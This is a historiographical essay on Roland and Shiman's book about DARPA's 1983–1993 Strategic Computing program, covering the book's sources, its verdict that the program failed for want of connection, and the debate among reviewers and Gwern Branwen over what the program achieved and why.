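# The reception of Roland and Shiman's Strategic Computing and its use in AI policy debates

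## The Strategic Computing program and the book's verdict on it

Strategic Computing, also called the Strategic Computing Initiative, was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason like people. DARPA planned to advance computer chips, computer architecture and AI software together, then combine them into working military systems. Parts of the program did well, but it never achieved machine intelligence.

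*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) follows the program from its first sketch to its quiet end. Alex Roland was a historian at Duke University, and Philip Shiman was his research associate. People have since used the book as evidence in debates about AI booms and how governments should fund research, so how the two men did their research matters as well as what they concluded.

### Origins and money

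The idea came from Robert Kahn, an electrical engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. He took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. Funding for basic computer research had shrunk in the mid-1970s, and Kahn wanted to restore it. He thought the country had more good researchers than it was supporting, and that microelectronics, computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI were all close to major advances (p. 33). Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, agreed, but he had to sell the idea to Congress.

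Japan's computing plans provided the argument for Strategic Computing. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build computers with human intelligence. The project alarmed Congress, and *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and writer Pamela McCorduck, added to the alarm. When Cooper asked for $50 million to start the program, a leading House staff member urged him to spend substantially more (p. 92).

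Kahn and Cooper were much calmer, having visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were well behind in AI and on the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said (p. 93). Still, Roland and Shiman count the Fifth Generation among Kahn's motives, and his first written proposal, in September 1982, had already justified the spending by competition with Japan. But Kahn had wanted the money before the Japanese announced anything. President Reagan's defense buildup made it available, and Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

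All of the program's funding came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, so no researcher had to lose a grant to pay for it. The agency's accounts, which Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, add up to $1,000,417,775.68 (p. 333). That total is less exact than it looks, because the documents do not show whether the sums are commitments or payments, and because secret funds passed in and out of the budget. A former DARPA official told the historians that the secret funds coming in roughly equalled those going out.

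### The pyramid and the time line

Kahn pictured the program as a pyramid. In the final plan, of October 1983, the bottom layer was infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a service for manufacturing experimental chips. The next layers up were microelectronics, then computer architectures, then AI software. The layer above those contained three military applications, one for each armed service: a self-driving land vehicle for reconnaissance, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a battle management system for naval commanders. The peak was the general goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology.

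Each layer depended on the one beneath it. The land vehicle, for instance, was supposed to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, planning its route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA's planners estimated that this would require an expert system (a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists) with about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rule firings a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second (p. 75). The vehicle therefore needed faster computers, which needed better chips, and all of these had to arrive more or less on schedule.

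Kahn and Cooper disagreed about what would drive progress through the pyramid. Kahn believed in technology push, which means building general technology and letting uses follow. His 1982 proposal asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, and he expected only one or two specific applications to reach critical mass in that time. Cooper believed in pull, which means choosing an application, setting dates and measurable targets, and developing whatever the application needs. He had run a NASA space center and knew how engineers there worked toward milestones. He also thought generals and members of Congress would pay only for something they could picture.

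Underlying the quarrel over salesmanship was a disagreement about whether research can be scheduled. Kahn held that engineers on a project like the Apollo moon landings can name their milestones in advance because they apply methods they already have, whereas in research at the edge of knowledge, each result determines what to try next. He liked to compare Cooper's demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find (p. 61). Cooper could answer that without some measure of progress, nobody would know whether the money was being wasted or how much was enough.

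They never settled the matter. While Kahn was in the hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan. Her version reversed Kahn's logic by having applications set the requirements for AI software, the software set those for architectures, and the architectures set those for chips (p. 74). Yet her plan, like the previous draft, included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's time lines, which Roland and Shiman call "incompatible representations of fundamentally different paradigms" (p. 71).

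Work on the applications began at the same time as work on the technology they were supposed to use. Their managers could either design around parts that did not exist yet or buy what was already on the market, in which case the applications would not pull the technology forward. Roland and Shiman trace much of the later trouble to two gaps in the plan (p. 114): nobody had decided whether the applications were meant to pull the technology or only to win funding, and nobody had explained how uncertain research in one layer would deliver predictable products to the layer above.

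### Eight ways to run a program

Conway and Kahn fought for control through 1984, and Cooper moved offices and titles around to keep them apart. All three founders left within months of one another in 1985. The program had no office of its own inside DARPA and no head from about February of that year until June 1986. DARPA had six directors between 1983 and 1993, not counting acting ones.

Roland and Shiman count "at least eight" attempts to impose a management scheme on the program (p. 321). The default was DARPA's tradition of high-risk, high-gain investment, which they regard as more a philosophy than a technique. Kahn kept the plan in his head and meant to follow the research where it led, while Cooper wanted products by set dates. Conway was supposed to reconcile the two approaches through careful process, but her feud with Kahn ended that effort. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI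 work, then assigned a single contractor to assemble the pieces other researchers produced, but he left before anyone could tell whether this worked.

Saul Amarel, the AI researcher who succeeded Kahn, doubted Ohlander's approach. He thought contractors should work on a shared system from the start, instead of solving their own problems and leaving someone else to combine the solutions. Amarel merged the office that ran the applications with the one that ran most of the underlying research, then spent much of his two years trying to recover money lost to budget cuts. His successor, Jack Schwartz, thought it was conceited to suppose that anyone could orchestrate a technology this complex. He funded only work that was already progressing, so he backed new computer architectures and withheld money from expert systems.

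The eighth scheme belonged to Stephen Squires, who began as manager of the architecture work. Squires gave new ideas small sums at first, then larger ones as they proved scalable. He also had researchers change one component of a working system at a time to see what each change did. Roland and Shiman rate his scheme the most sophisticated of the eight and "arguably the most successful" (p. 323). It worked best for computers. By 1991, by their account, Squires had given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing speed for its own sake, aiming for a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second (p. 313).

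By then he had a new program to pursue it in. Several federal agencies had been planning a joint effort in high performance computing since 1987, and Congress put it into law in December 1991. It aimed to solve "grand challenges," very large computing problems, many of which split naturally into parts that separate processors can work on at once. Most AI problems of the time did not split that way, so the fast parallel machines that DARPA had paid for suited the new goal much better than the old one. In June 1991 DARPA divided its computing office into one for AI and software and another for hardware. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and the historians write that "only the accountants noticed" (p. 317).

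### How the book was made

DARPA itself commissioned the history. In November 1992 Roland and Shiman met Squires, by then head of one of its computing offices, who wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues and to write the story as the interviewees saw it. The historians insisted on other evidence. Roland recalls in the preface that each side seems to have left the meeting believing the other had given way (p. xii).

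Settling the contract took eight months. Duke University offered the historians' best effort to understand the program, but DARPA's agents demanded a manuscript that the agency would find acceptable. A second contract, signed in February 1995, required approval before publication. Howard Frank, who had just taken over the sponsoring office, soon decided to cancel the project because he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. He relented, then withdrew support again. When DARPA would not confirm in writing that the remaining money was available, Roland ended the project early, and he and Duke covered the shortfall. Shiman, who had done most of the research and drafted four of the ten chapters, but not the conclusion, left at that point.

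The historians never got the free access to records that DARPA had promised. DARPA staff mostly could not see why anyone would want the files, and the historians did not suspect a cover-up. Many of the computing office's papers had disappeared when the agency moved buildings, and the best documents turned up in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. People usually laughed when asked for their e-mail, although Ohlander handed over all of his. Conway brought stacks of papers to her interview but would not let the historians read them. Squires kept sixty to seventy boxes as a private archive, and Shiman got through about a dozen, partly by going back when Squires was not there (p. 402).

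The broken contract probably helped the book's independence, since DARPA was no longer paying by the time Roland finished it. The gaps in the records are a more serious worry. The account of who ran what, when, and under which plan is well supported, because successive drafts of the plan survive and the historians interviewed more than fifty people. Their account of why managers cut or favored particular projects is less secure. People tend to discuss such reasons in e-mail, and most of the interviews date from 1993 to 1995, when memories of the early years were a decade old. Official papers do not make up for these gaps. When the historians asked the project's advisory board for one program document that they could take at face value, nobody could think of any (p. 397).

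The historians checked interviews and documents against each other and asked veterans of the program to correct their draft. This helps catch factual errors, but it also gives insiders another chance to shape the account. Roland says in the acknowledgments that he became good friends with Clinton Kelly, who had managed the land vehicle. Squires, whose methods come out best, commissioned the history. The book is not lenient with him, though, and reports that he lost his post in August 1993 after complaints that DARPA had favored two computer makers. Still, readers have more reason to trust the book's chronology than its ranking of the managers.

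### The verdict

Roland and Shiman judge the program by "connection," by which they mean joining separately developed technologies, and the people working on them, into one system that someone can use. They use this test because DARPA had set connection as its own goal (p. 4). They conclude that the program "failed for want of connection" (p. 329).

Many of the components passed their own tests. The chip service let university researchers have their designs manufactured, and it outlived the program. Computers with very large numbers of processors, once a doubtful idea, became real products, though they remained hard to program. Work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983 (p. 328). Computer vision and expert systems, the two AI fields that had looked most promising, were the most disappointing. Of the three original applications, only battle management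 reached its users, as a pair of planning systems for the Navy; DARPA canceled the other two. Networking stayed outside the program for years because its manager preferred a smaller budget and less attention.

Roland and Shiman give two explanations for the failure that are hard to reconcile. The first is that managers came and went too fast, ran the program "erratically" (p. 324), and had no consistent way to tell promising work from dead ends. Partly for that reason, they produced "a camel instead of a horse" (p. 325). The second is that the job was impossible. An Apollo spacecraft can be planned because its parts exist or are within reach, but Strategic Computing had to invent its parts, and no one can plan in advance how to connect parts that haven't been invented. On the last page, Roland and Shiman find it "hard to see how it might have succeeded" (p. 331). If that is right, better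 managers would not have saved the program, and poor management explains little of its failure. Roland and Shiman never choose outright between the two explanations, but they lean toward the second in their closing paragraphs.

Roland and Shiman write that the program's history "suggests" that basic research of this kind should aim for a broad range of capabilities in the technology base "and leave integration to others" (p. 325). This is close to what Kahn wanted in 1982. The advice is a single sentence based on one program, and it gives no reason to avoid building large systems out of parts that already work. They also think Congress should require a formal post-mortem on any research program of this size because, they argue, agencies promise too much in order to win the money and then have every reason to hide the result (p. 330).

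Roland and Shiman judge the program's value for money more favorably than the word "failed" might suggest. They describe it as "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base" (p. 331) and think it probably spent that money at least as well as most government research programs do. Their conclusion offers no comparative figures to support this, and they concede that their study cannot provide the technical and managerial appraisal that a billion-dollar program deserves. They also thought it too early for a final judgment, because the technologies DARPA had supported might need years, perhaps decades, to mature (p. 6).

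## What the first reviewers said

Three reviews of the book appeared within about two years of its publication. John Alic, who writes on technology policy, reviewed it in *Computer technology*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 2003. James Cortada, a historian of computing who worked at IBM, reviewed it the same year in *Business History Review*. Jonathan Bowen, a professor of computing at South Bank University in London, reviewed it in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, published in *Times Higher Education* in February 2004. All three thought the book was good history. Cortada and Bowen concluded from it that the program had failed, but Alic thought it would be misleading to say so.

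### The book as history

Alic called the book "exemplary for what it is," a work in the history of technology. His reservations were about its usefulness for policy. A policy reader would first ask how the $1 billion compared with what DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work before and after Congress added the new money, and he found that the book did not try to answer this. He also thought Roland and Shiman paid more attention to individuals than to institutions and did not go far into the technology.

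His complaint about funding is his best one, because Roland and Shiman say in their introduction that they will compare the program with others inside and outside government (p. 6). They mention in passing that the Defense Department planned to spend $320.5 million over six years on better chips for weapons, and that an industry consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, spent about $300 million in eight years (pp. 51–52). These figures are not enough for a baseline, and without one the historians' favorable view of the program's value for money is hard to check.

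Bowen found the book "very inward looking." Apart from what he called a brief mention of Japan's Fifth Generation, he saw no international context. He said it left out two information technology research programs of the 1980s, the European Esprit and the British Alvey. Japan in fact comes up throughout the book, from the alarm in Congress to the near-destruction of American memory-chip production (p. 300), so that part of his criticism was unfair. But he was right about Europe, and the index has no entry for either program.

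The omission weakens the book's argument. Roland and Shiman waver between blaming poor management and calling the task impossible, and those explanations are very hard to separate by studying one program. Other programs in the same field and decade, run by different people, would have let them test the explanations.

Cortada had the fewest complaints. He recommended the book to business managers who deal with the Pentagon and to officials who run complex research. His strongest point was that it adds to the history of DARPA by documenting how much the agency kept spending, and on how many technologies at once, into the 1990s. People who know DARPA for its work on the Internet might suppose that its role in computing shrank after that work. But Cortada was too generous about the evidence. He thought the historians had apparently seen all the relevant material when they had not.

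Cortada also liked the attention to individuals that had bothered Alic. He thought the chapters on DARPA's directors showed how personal agendas mixed with the interests of Congress, the White House and the armed services. Cortada's view seems the better one for this program, because each new manager brought a new plan. Veterans of the program would probably have sided with Alic, since most wanted the historians to convey the excitement of the technology and leave out "people and politics" (p. xiv).

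Kahn and Conway seem not to have answered the book in print, but some insiders commented on it before publication. Ohlander read the whole manuscript, as did John Toole, who took over Squires's office in 1993 (p. xvi). Kahn sent comments on an early draft in June 1995, and Roland and Shiman cite those comments as their source for crediting him and one other person with writing the technical parts of the winning bid to build the ARPANET (pp. 19, 338).

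### Factual corrections

Alic pointed out two errors. The first is the claim that President Reagan "practically doubled defense spending in his first year." Defense outlays actually rose by 18 percent from 1981 to 1982, or 9 percent after inflation, and by less in the years that followed. The mistake is large, but it doesn't damage the historians' argument, which requires only that Reagan was willing to spend more on defense research, as he was.

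The second possible error concerns why DARPA put much of its early chip money into gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that would have to outperform silicon to be worth using. One explanation is that gallium arsenide better withstands the radiation from a nuclear blast. According to Alic, most observers at the time thought DARPA had to look beyond silicon because the Office of the Secretary of Defense had given a near-monopoly on silicon chip research to a different program, Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC). He wrote that Roland and Shiman seemed not to know this.

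The book gives his complaint some support. Roland and Shiman twice describe VHSIC as an effort begun in 1979 to get up-to-date chips into weapons (pp. 51 and 126), but don't mention a directive about silicon in either place. They give another reason for the rise of gallium arsenide. DARPA's planners had been counting on the Josephson junction, a very fast switch that must be kept near absolute zero. When enthusiasm for it faded in 1983, gallium arsenide became more prominent in the plan (pp. 118–119).

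Both accounts could be true. The trouble with the Josephson junction would explain why DARPA needed a replacement, and the directive would explain why the replacement was not silicon. But Alic cites no document. DARPA also ran its own chip design and fabrication program alongside VHSIC (pp. 126–127), so any monopoly must have had large exceptions.

Little of the program's money was at stake. Cooper soon gave up the main gallium arsenide work to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program, and by the end of fiscal year 1986 microelectronics accounted for only 4 percent of Strategic Computing's spending (p. 119). But if Alic is right, the directive matters because another Pentagon office had already limited DARPA's choices in chips, on which every higher layer of Kahn's pyramid was supposed to depend.

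Bowen also noted that some people, encouraged by the similar names, took Strategic Computing for the computing arm of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of the relationship that critics feared, but they did find that the two programs competed for money. Reagan shielded missile defense from the budget cuts of the mid-1980s, so the cuts fell more heavily on programs like Strategic Computing (p. 326).

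### The missing verdict

After more than 300 pages, Alic was still unsure what to make of the program. He complained that the historians gave no concise, plain verdict, perhaps because their profession regards such verdicts as crude. Taken literally, the complaint is wrong, since Roland and Shiman write in the introduction that "the connection failed" (p. 2) and repeat the judgment in the conclusion. Bowen found it easily, and told readers short of time that the conclusion offered a good summary and analysis.

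Still, it is easy to see why Alic felt lost. The program's veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. Roland says in the preface that he looked for an account they could all accept, never found one, and decided to present the competing interpretations fairly and let readers judge (p. xiv). Much of the conclusion does this by taking the program's audiences in turn. For those in Congress who wanted an answer to Japan, the program was "a great success" (p. 326). For people who never thought of it as an AI program, the failure to achieve machine intelligence is "neither surprising nor remarkable" (p. 325). The plain verdict comes only after several pages, and two pages later Roland and Shiman praise the program's value for money.

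Alic preferred *Model Research*, Roland's 1985 history of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the agency that NASA absorbed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. He thought its details built up to a clear picture of an agency that destroyed itself by being too cautious. The comparison is a little unfair to the later book, because the aeronautics committee came to a definite end, while the Strategic Computing program faded into a successor. But a policy reader still wants to know whether the government should try such a program again, and how, and Roland and Shiman spend only a few sentences on that.

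### Did the program fail?

Cortada gave the most damning account. He said DARPA set out to build AI tools, spent $1 billion and failed, because its leaders kept changing, its priorities were erratic and nobody held it to account. The charge about accountability is the strongest. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's directors never listed the program among the agency's successes when they asked Congress for money (p. 317). In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed that DARPA had quietly moved from machine intelligence to high performance computing, but Congress did not ask for an explanation (p. 330).

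In several places, though, Cortada told a harsher story than the book does. He borrowed the historians' line about a camel and a horse, and blamed the camel on DARPA's failure to fund promising projects and cut failing ones. By Roland and Shiman's account, the managers did both but had trouble telling which projects were which (pp. 324–325). That is a harder problem, because deciding to be more ruthless doesn't help a manager who can't tell which research will work.

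Cortada's review conveys what the book says about management reasonably well, but what it says about results poorly. He wrote that the money began to dry up in the late 1980s, after DARPA's investments in private companies had produced little of importance. Roland and Shiman describe budget cuts in 1986 and 1987, but they say funding was strong again when Barry Boehm took over the computing office in November 1989 (p. 305). Cortada also treated "expert systems" as a later name for AI, when they are one branch of it, and said that only the Navy got anything from the AI work. That leaves out speech recognition, which reached both military and commercial users (p. 328), and DART, a transport planning tool that the military used in the Gulf War.

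Bowen agreed that the program failed but was less inclined to blame anyone. He wrote that DARPA took a high-risk approach in which too many unknowns had to work at once, so it "unsurprisingly failed overall." He added that the self-driving land vehicle never had a real customer, because the Army had not committed to the idea. His view is close to the more forgiving of the book's two explanations. Roland and Shiman guess that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail (p. 330), and if that is roughly right, one more failure is weak evidence of bad management.

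Alic objected to the word itself. He argued that people judge research by whether other scientists cite it and build on it, commercial products by whether they sell, and weapons by how they perform in the field. After the Air Force declined to fly its B-1B bombers in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, few observers could still believe the planes had been worth the more than $30 billion spent on them. The Strategic Computing program was partly research, partly product development and partly military procurement, but not enough of any one for the usual test to work. Its goals also had to change as researchers learned what was possible.

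He thought it was too soon to tell in any case. Military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, and the program had ended only a decade before he wrote. He conceded that civilian spin-offs looked scarce. Thinking Machines, the program's best-known company, supplied 90 percent of its parallel computers to federal agencies or defense contractors before it went bankrupt. But the ARPANET and its successors had grown for decades before the public noticed them.

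This is a good argument against calling the money wasted, but a much weaker reply to the claim that the program failed, because DARPA's own 1983 plan set goals and dates by which to judge it. Alic could reply that the dates were meant to sell the program, and Kahn might well have agreed, but Congress funded it partly because of them. Cortada and Bowen were judging whether DARPA did what it had promised, while Alic was asking what the research might eventually be worth, which nobody could know in 2003.

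### Bowen's question about networking

Bowen ended by noting that while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. Bowen asked what might have happened if Strategic Computing had paid for networking research instead, and found the neglect of networking odd, given that Kahn had helped design the protocols the Internet runs on.

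The original plan lists networks as the first of six kinds of infrastructure (p. 117), and Roland and Shiman write that Kahn considered them central. But Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's networking research, kept it out of the program to avoid attention. By the time networking joined the program in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in government support for it. The historians call networking's absence the "great lacuna" in the program's infrastructure work (p. 327).

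DARPA kept funding networking research outside Strategic Computing, and the program's money was all new, so AI did not take any away from networking. The alternative was therefore a larger networking effort with more politicians watching it, which would not obviously have been better. Leiner evidently thought it would be worse, and Bowen's own example suggests that a lack of money was not what held back the Web. More funding might have kept DARPA in the lead for longer, but nothing in the book indicates that it would have produced the Web sooner.

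## Whether the program failed, and why

Nobody claims that DARPA had built an intelligent machine by 1993. People disagree about how much that matters, given what the program produced along the way, and about whether better managers could have built one. The independent writer Gwern Branwen discusses both questions in *ARPA and SCI* (2018), a long review of the book. His answer on whether the program succeeded is a "definite, unqualified—maybe."

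The book's first reviewers already disagreed over the word "failed." The program clearly failed to meet the goal DARPA set in 1983. If its by-products count, we have to ask whether each would have existed without the program, and the answers vary a lot.

### What the money bought

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the self-driving land vehicle and tested it near Denver. It was a diesel-powered box on eight wheels, ten feet high. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, it followed 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds, about the speed of a slow walk. Its software found the edges of the road in video images, calculated a line down the middle and steered along it. When the software lost the road, the vehicle could drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance (pp. 226–228).

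Finding the road's edges was much harder than anyone had expected. The system's performance changed from day to day with the light. In the fall, glare from the low sun on polished pebbles in the asphalt interfered with detection, and so did tree shadows, repair patches and dirt tracked onto the pavement by heavy vehicles. One road-following program ran quickly because it assumed the ground was flat, but it failed on hills. Another handled hills but not curves. A program that could handle both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers (p. 234).

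By November 1987 the vehicle could reach 20 kilometers an hour and steer around plastic trash cans. That summer it had driven cross-country on a route it chose itself from a digital map, which Roland and Shiman call a first for an autonomous vehicle (p. 245). This was progress, but the vehicle was still far short of the planned 60 kilometers an hour. DARPA canceled it in April 1988. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white (p. 246).

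Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile built a smaller vehicle, Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. The program paid for it to try riskier software, and the university kept improving it after DARPA canceled the larger machine. A successor, Navlab II, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway (p. 247). Branwen calls the program's vehicles direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of driverless car races first held in 2004, and credits those races with starting the self-driving car industry.

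The link is plausible, but Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit. A later DARPA program paid for Navlab II, which used neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted. Branwen suggests only that the earlier vehicles may have encouraged DARPA to hold the races. Roland and Shiman published their book before the first race, so they could not have considered this legacy.

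The program has a better claim to success in parallel computing. Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT for AI research, and Thinking Machines, a company he helped found, sold it. The second model had up to 65,536 simple processors and by 1988 could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion operations a second on large problems (p. 271). DARPA placed at least sixteen of the machines with users. Branwen considers this a big success because it proved that people could build, program and sell computers made of thousands of weak processors.

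Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Roland and Shiman report a view that DARPA's support had hurt the company by shielding it from the market for too long (p. 329). The bankruptcy is better evidence about the company than about parallel computing. In late 1996 Intel, which had also received DARPA money, linked 7,264 Pentium processors at Sandia National Laboratories and passed a trillion operations a second (p. 395), the speed Squires had sought. Other agencies had joined the effort by then, so Roland and Shiman do not credit Strategic Computing alone with reaching that speed.

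MOSIS, the chip-making service, cut costs by putting many customers' designs on one silicon wafer. Branwen writes that researchers could e-mail a design and have working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars, and that the service handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year. The service's projects included early graphics chips and the MIPS processor. MOSIS was plainly useful, but Kahn had funded it before Strategic Computing began (p. 326), so the program deserves credit for supporting and expanding it but not for the idea.

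The clearest AI success the book reports is in speech recognition, which DARPA had given up on in 1976. In the 1980s researchers combined two statistical methods. One estimated which of 48 basic sounds a speaker had made, and the other used neighboring words to choose between words that sound alike, such as "right" over "write" after "turn" (p. 210). The goal was to recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with natural grammar and moderate background noise. Roland and Shiman write that such systems were running by the end of the program and that results exceeded the plan's numerical targets (p. 211).

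Roland and Shiman's later chapters make the claim that the speech work beat its original targets look too generous. In the fall of 1989, the best system that could recognize any speaker had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the program's systems could not yet handle natural grammar or noisy, stressful conditions. The manager of the speech work was aiming for 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993 (p. 307). Spontaneous speech is harder to recognize than careful speech, so this target is not strictly comparable with the original one. Still, the book does not show how researchers got from 1,000 words in 1989 to more than 10,000 less than four years later. The progress was real and led to commercial products, but the claim about the targets needs better evidence.

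### What DART saved

The largest claims concern DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. Military planners used to work out largely by hand which ships and aircraft would carry which units, how to load them and where to send them. A major move could take weeks to plan. DART used expert-system methods to cut the planning time to hours, and could produce more than one plan. In 1990 the military used it to plan the move of VII Corps, a large Army force, from Europe to the Persian Gulf (p. 306).

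Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have contributed enough" to the Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI (pp. 328–329), but they give no source. Branwen turns this into the much bigger claim that DART saved the Defense Department more than the whole program had cost. AI research accounted for only about a fifth of the program's budget in 1986 and 1987, although the share would be larger if the military applications counted as AI.

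Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, made an even bigger claim. Branwen quotes a 2002 article by Hedberg, *DART*, which cites Reis as saying that the tool had repaid 30 years of DARPA's investment in AI within a few months. Reis was in a good position to know, but he also had an obvious interest in the answer. The quoted passage gives no figure for the savings or for the 30 years of spending. As Branwen points out, even if the statement is true, it may mainly reflect how expensive wars are, how inefficient the old planning was, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

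Checking either claim would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, which neither Branwen nor the historians offer. There is good evidence that the military used DART and found it valuable, but only hearsay that it saved more than it cost.

DART also succeeded by being much less ambitious than the original program. Boehm, then head of the computing office, chose it as one of four small applications with well-defined problems and realistic aims (pp. 305–306). Most of the other by-products likewise did not need the rest of Kahn's pyramid to work. MOSIS was useful to chip designers regardless of progress in AI, and scientists and engineers became the users of the parallel computers. Speech recognition is the main exception, since it reached its targets partly because faster computers became available (p. 243). The useful by-products suggest that the money was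 not wasted, but they are weak evidence for DARPA's original idea that all these technologies should advance together.

### Was the technology ready?

Branwen thinks managers had little to do with the failures, and that gallium arsenide chips, expert systems and autonomous robots disappointed because they did not work, were too hard, or needed more computing power than anyone had. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that the state of technology, more than people or politics, determines what can be built and when. For example, companies had strong commercial reasons to replace silicon in the two decades after the program, but gallium arsenide filled only a small niche.

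Branwen also argues that Roland and Shiman started out critical of this view and reluctantly came to accept it. Their conclusion supports this well, since they write there that the managers' story "appears to be one driven by the technology" (p. 325). But they accept only about half of the view, because on the last page they write that the program's history "remains silent on the issue of agency" (p. 331), meaning whether people can steer technology at all.

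The argument that "the time was not ripe" can explain any failure after the fact. Expert systems allow a fairer test of it, because DARPA's planners said in advance what was missing, and part of it later became available.

Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second (p. 195), which meant 15 times as many rules and 120 to 240 times the speed. The planners expected the speed to come from parallel computers. They promised a billion operations a second by 1992, and the Connection Machine passed that mark about four years early. Raw speed was then no longer the most obvious obstacle, but this does not prove that any machine could have run the planned system, because arithmetic operations are not the same as rule firings.

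Faster processing did not help people write the rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford spent twenty person-years writing 475 rules for MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis (p. 194). At that rate, about 24 rules per person per year, 100 people would need more than 12 years to write 30,000 rules. The rules also had to work together, and a large set is harder to understand and correct than a small one.

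DARPA knew this, and paid two California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to speed up the work. The companies were supposed to build general-purpose "shells," programs that supplied the reasoning machinery so that users only had to add knowledge about their field. IntelliCorp's shell was meant to combine abilities that researchers had never put together in a single program, including planning, reasoning about hypothetical situations and explaining its conclusions (p. 198).

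Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp managed it. Teknowledge's shell was late and deficient, and IntelliCorp mostly went back to building custom systems for individual customers. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's work, wrote in 1987 that the program was aiming for 10,000 rules or more, already well short of 30,000. In the 1992 edition of the same article, he made no predictions about speed and wrote that the field still had no theory of how to organize knowledge to keep large systems intelligible (pp. 208–209).

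Narrow expert systems worked. The Navy used one to track the readiness of its Pacific ships, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours (p. 266). The program failed to get from systems like this to a general one, which machine intelligence required. Branwen's explanation is that computers became fast enough to expose a problem that faster computers could not solve, and this seems largely right.

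### Could better managers have saved it?

The case against the managers begins with turnover. By the end of 1985, only a handful of the people who had planned the program in 1983 were still at DARPA (p. 251). Politically driven budget cuts did further damage, reducing the combined funds of DARPA's two main computing offices from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July (p. 262). Some of the military applications then did not get the parallel computers planned for them.

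Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, made the most controversial decisions after he took over the computing office in late 1987. He thought AI was possible in principle but could not be achieved with existing methods, and he likened the attempt to rowing to the moon. By 1989 he had cut the office's yearly budget for AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million (p. 275). On one trip to the West Coast, he had contractors take turns standing at the far end of a hotel dining hall and justifying their funding in 15 minutes or less (p. 205). He told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect less than full funding for the rest of their contracts and no new money after that.

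The best argument against these cuts is that they ended work before anyone could test it properly. The land vehicle is the clearest case. DARPA had always planned to give it better software and faster computers from the lower layers of the pyramid, but these began to arrive only in 1986 and 1987. A parallel computer from Carnegie Mellon reached Denver in the summer of 1987 (p. 244). A review panel visited the site that November, the day after the vehicle's best demonstration, and DARPA ended the development work on the panel's advice.

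Martin Marietta had also spent much of the vehicle's short life preparing for public demonstrations. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one of them (p. 236), which left outside researchers little time to try new software. This was an avoidable management failure, because DARPA would probably have learned more for the same money with fewer demonstrations and a later start.

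The electronic assistant for pilots ended similarly, though not because of Schwartz. After one of its two contractor teams gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something ready for an existing aircraft. The engineers fell back on conservative technology, and no such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s (pp. 283–284).

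The argument is weaker for expert systems. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had been working for about three years before Schwartz arrived, and were already struggling. The cuts did hurt. Richard Fikes, who led the work at IntelliCorp, left in October 1987 to find more stable funding, and after that nobody there worked on making the pieces fit together (p. 207). But Boehm later restored the AI money that Schwartz had cut (p. 306), and a general expert system still did not appear. Schwartz's cuts were also partly a response to the weakness of the technology, which his critics blame on the cuts. He had argued in print in 1987 that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming and not to any general principle of intelligence (pp. 204–205).

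Navlab offers a rough way to separate the two causes because it avoided most of the management trouble. Schwartz raised its budget, and the Carnegie Mellon team controlled its own software and had no schedule of public demonstrations to meet. Yet in 1991 the team still held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road (p. 247), and in 2002 Roland and Shiman wrote that none of the Navlab vehicles did what the 1983 plan had promised (p. 328). Navlab was only one project, and vision is only one part of machine intelligence, but the case suggests that steadier management would have produced better vehicles and still not reached the goal on time.

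Japan's Fifth Generation project also suggests that feuds and turnover at DARPA were not the main reason Strategic Computing failed. If they had been, we might expect a rival without those particular problems to have done better. Japan's government pursued intelligent computers in the same decade, under different managers, and also fell short. Branwen writes that most Western evaluations call the project a failure or at least not very productive. According to Roland and Shiman, it helped build up Japanese computing, but the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the period (p. 326).

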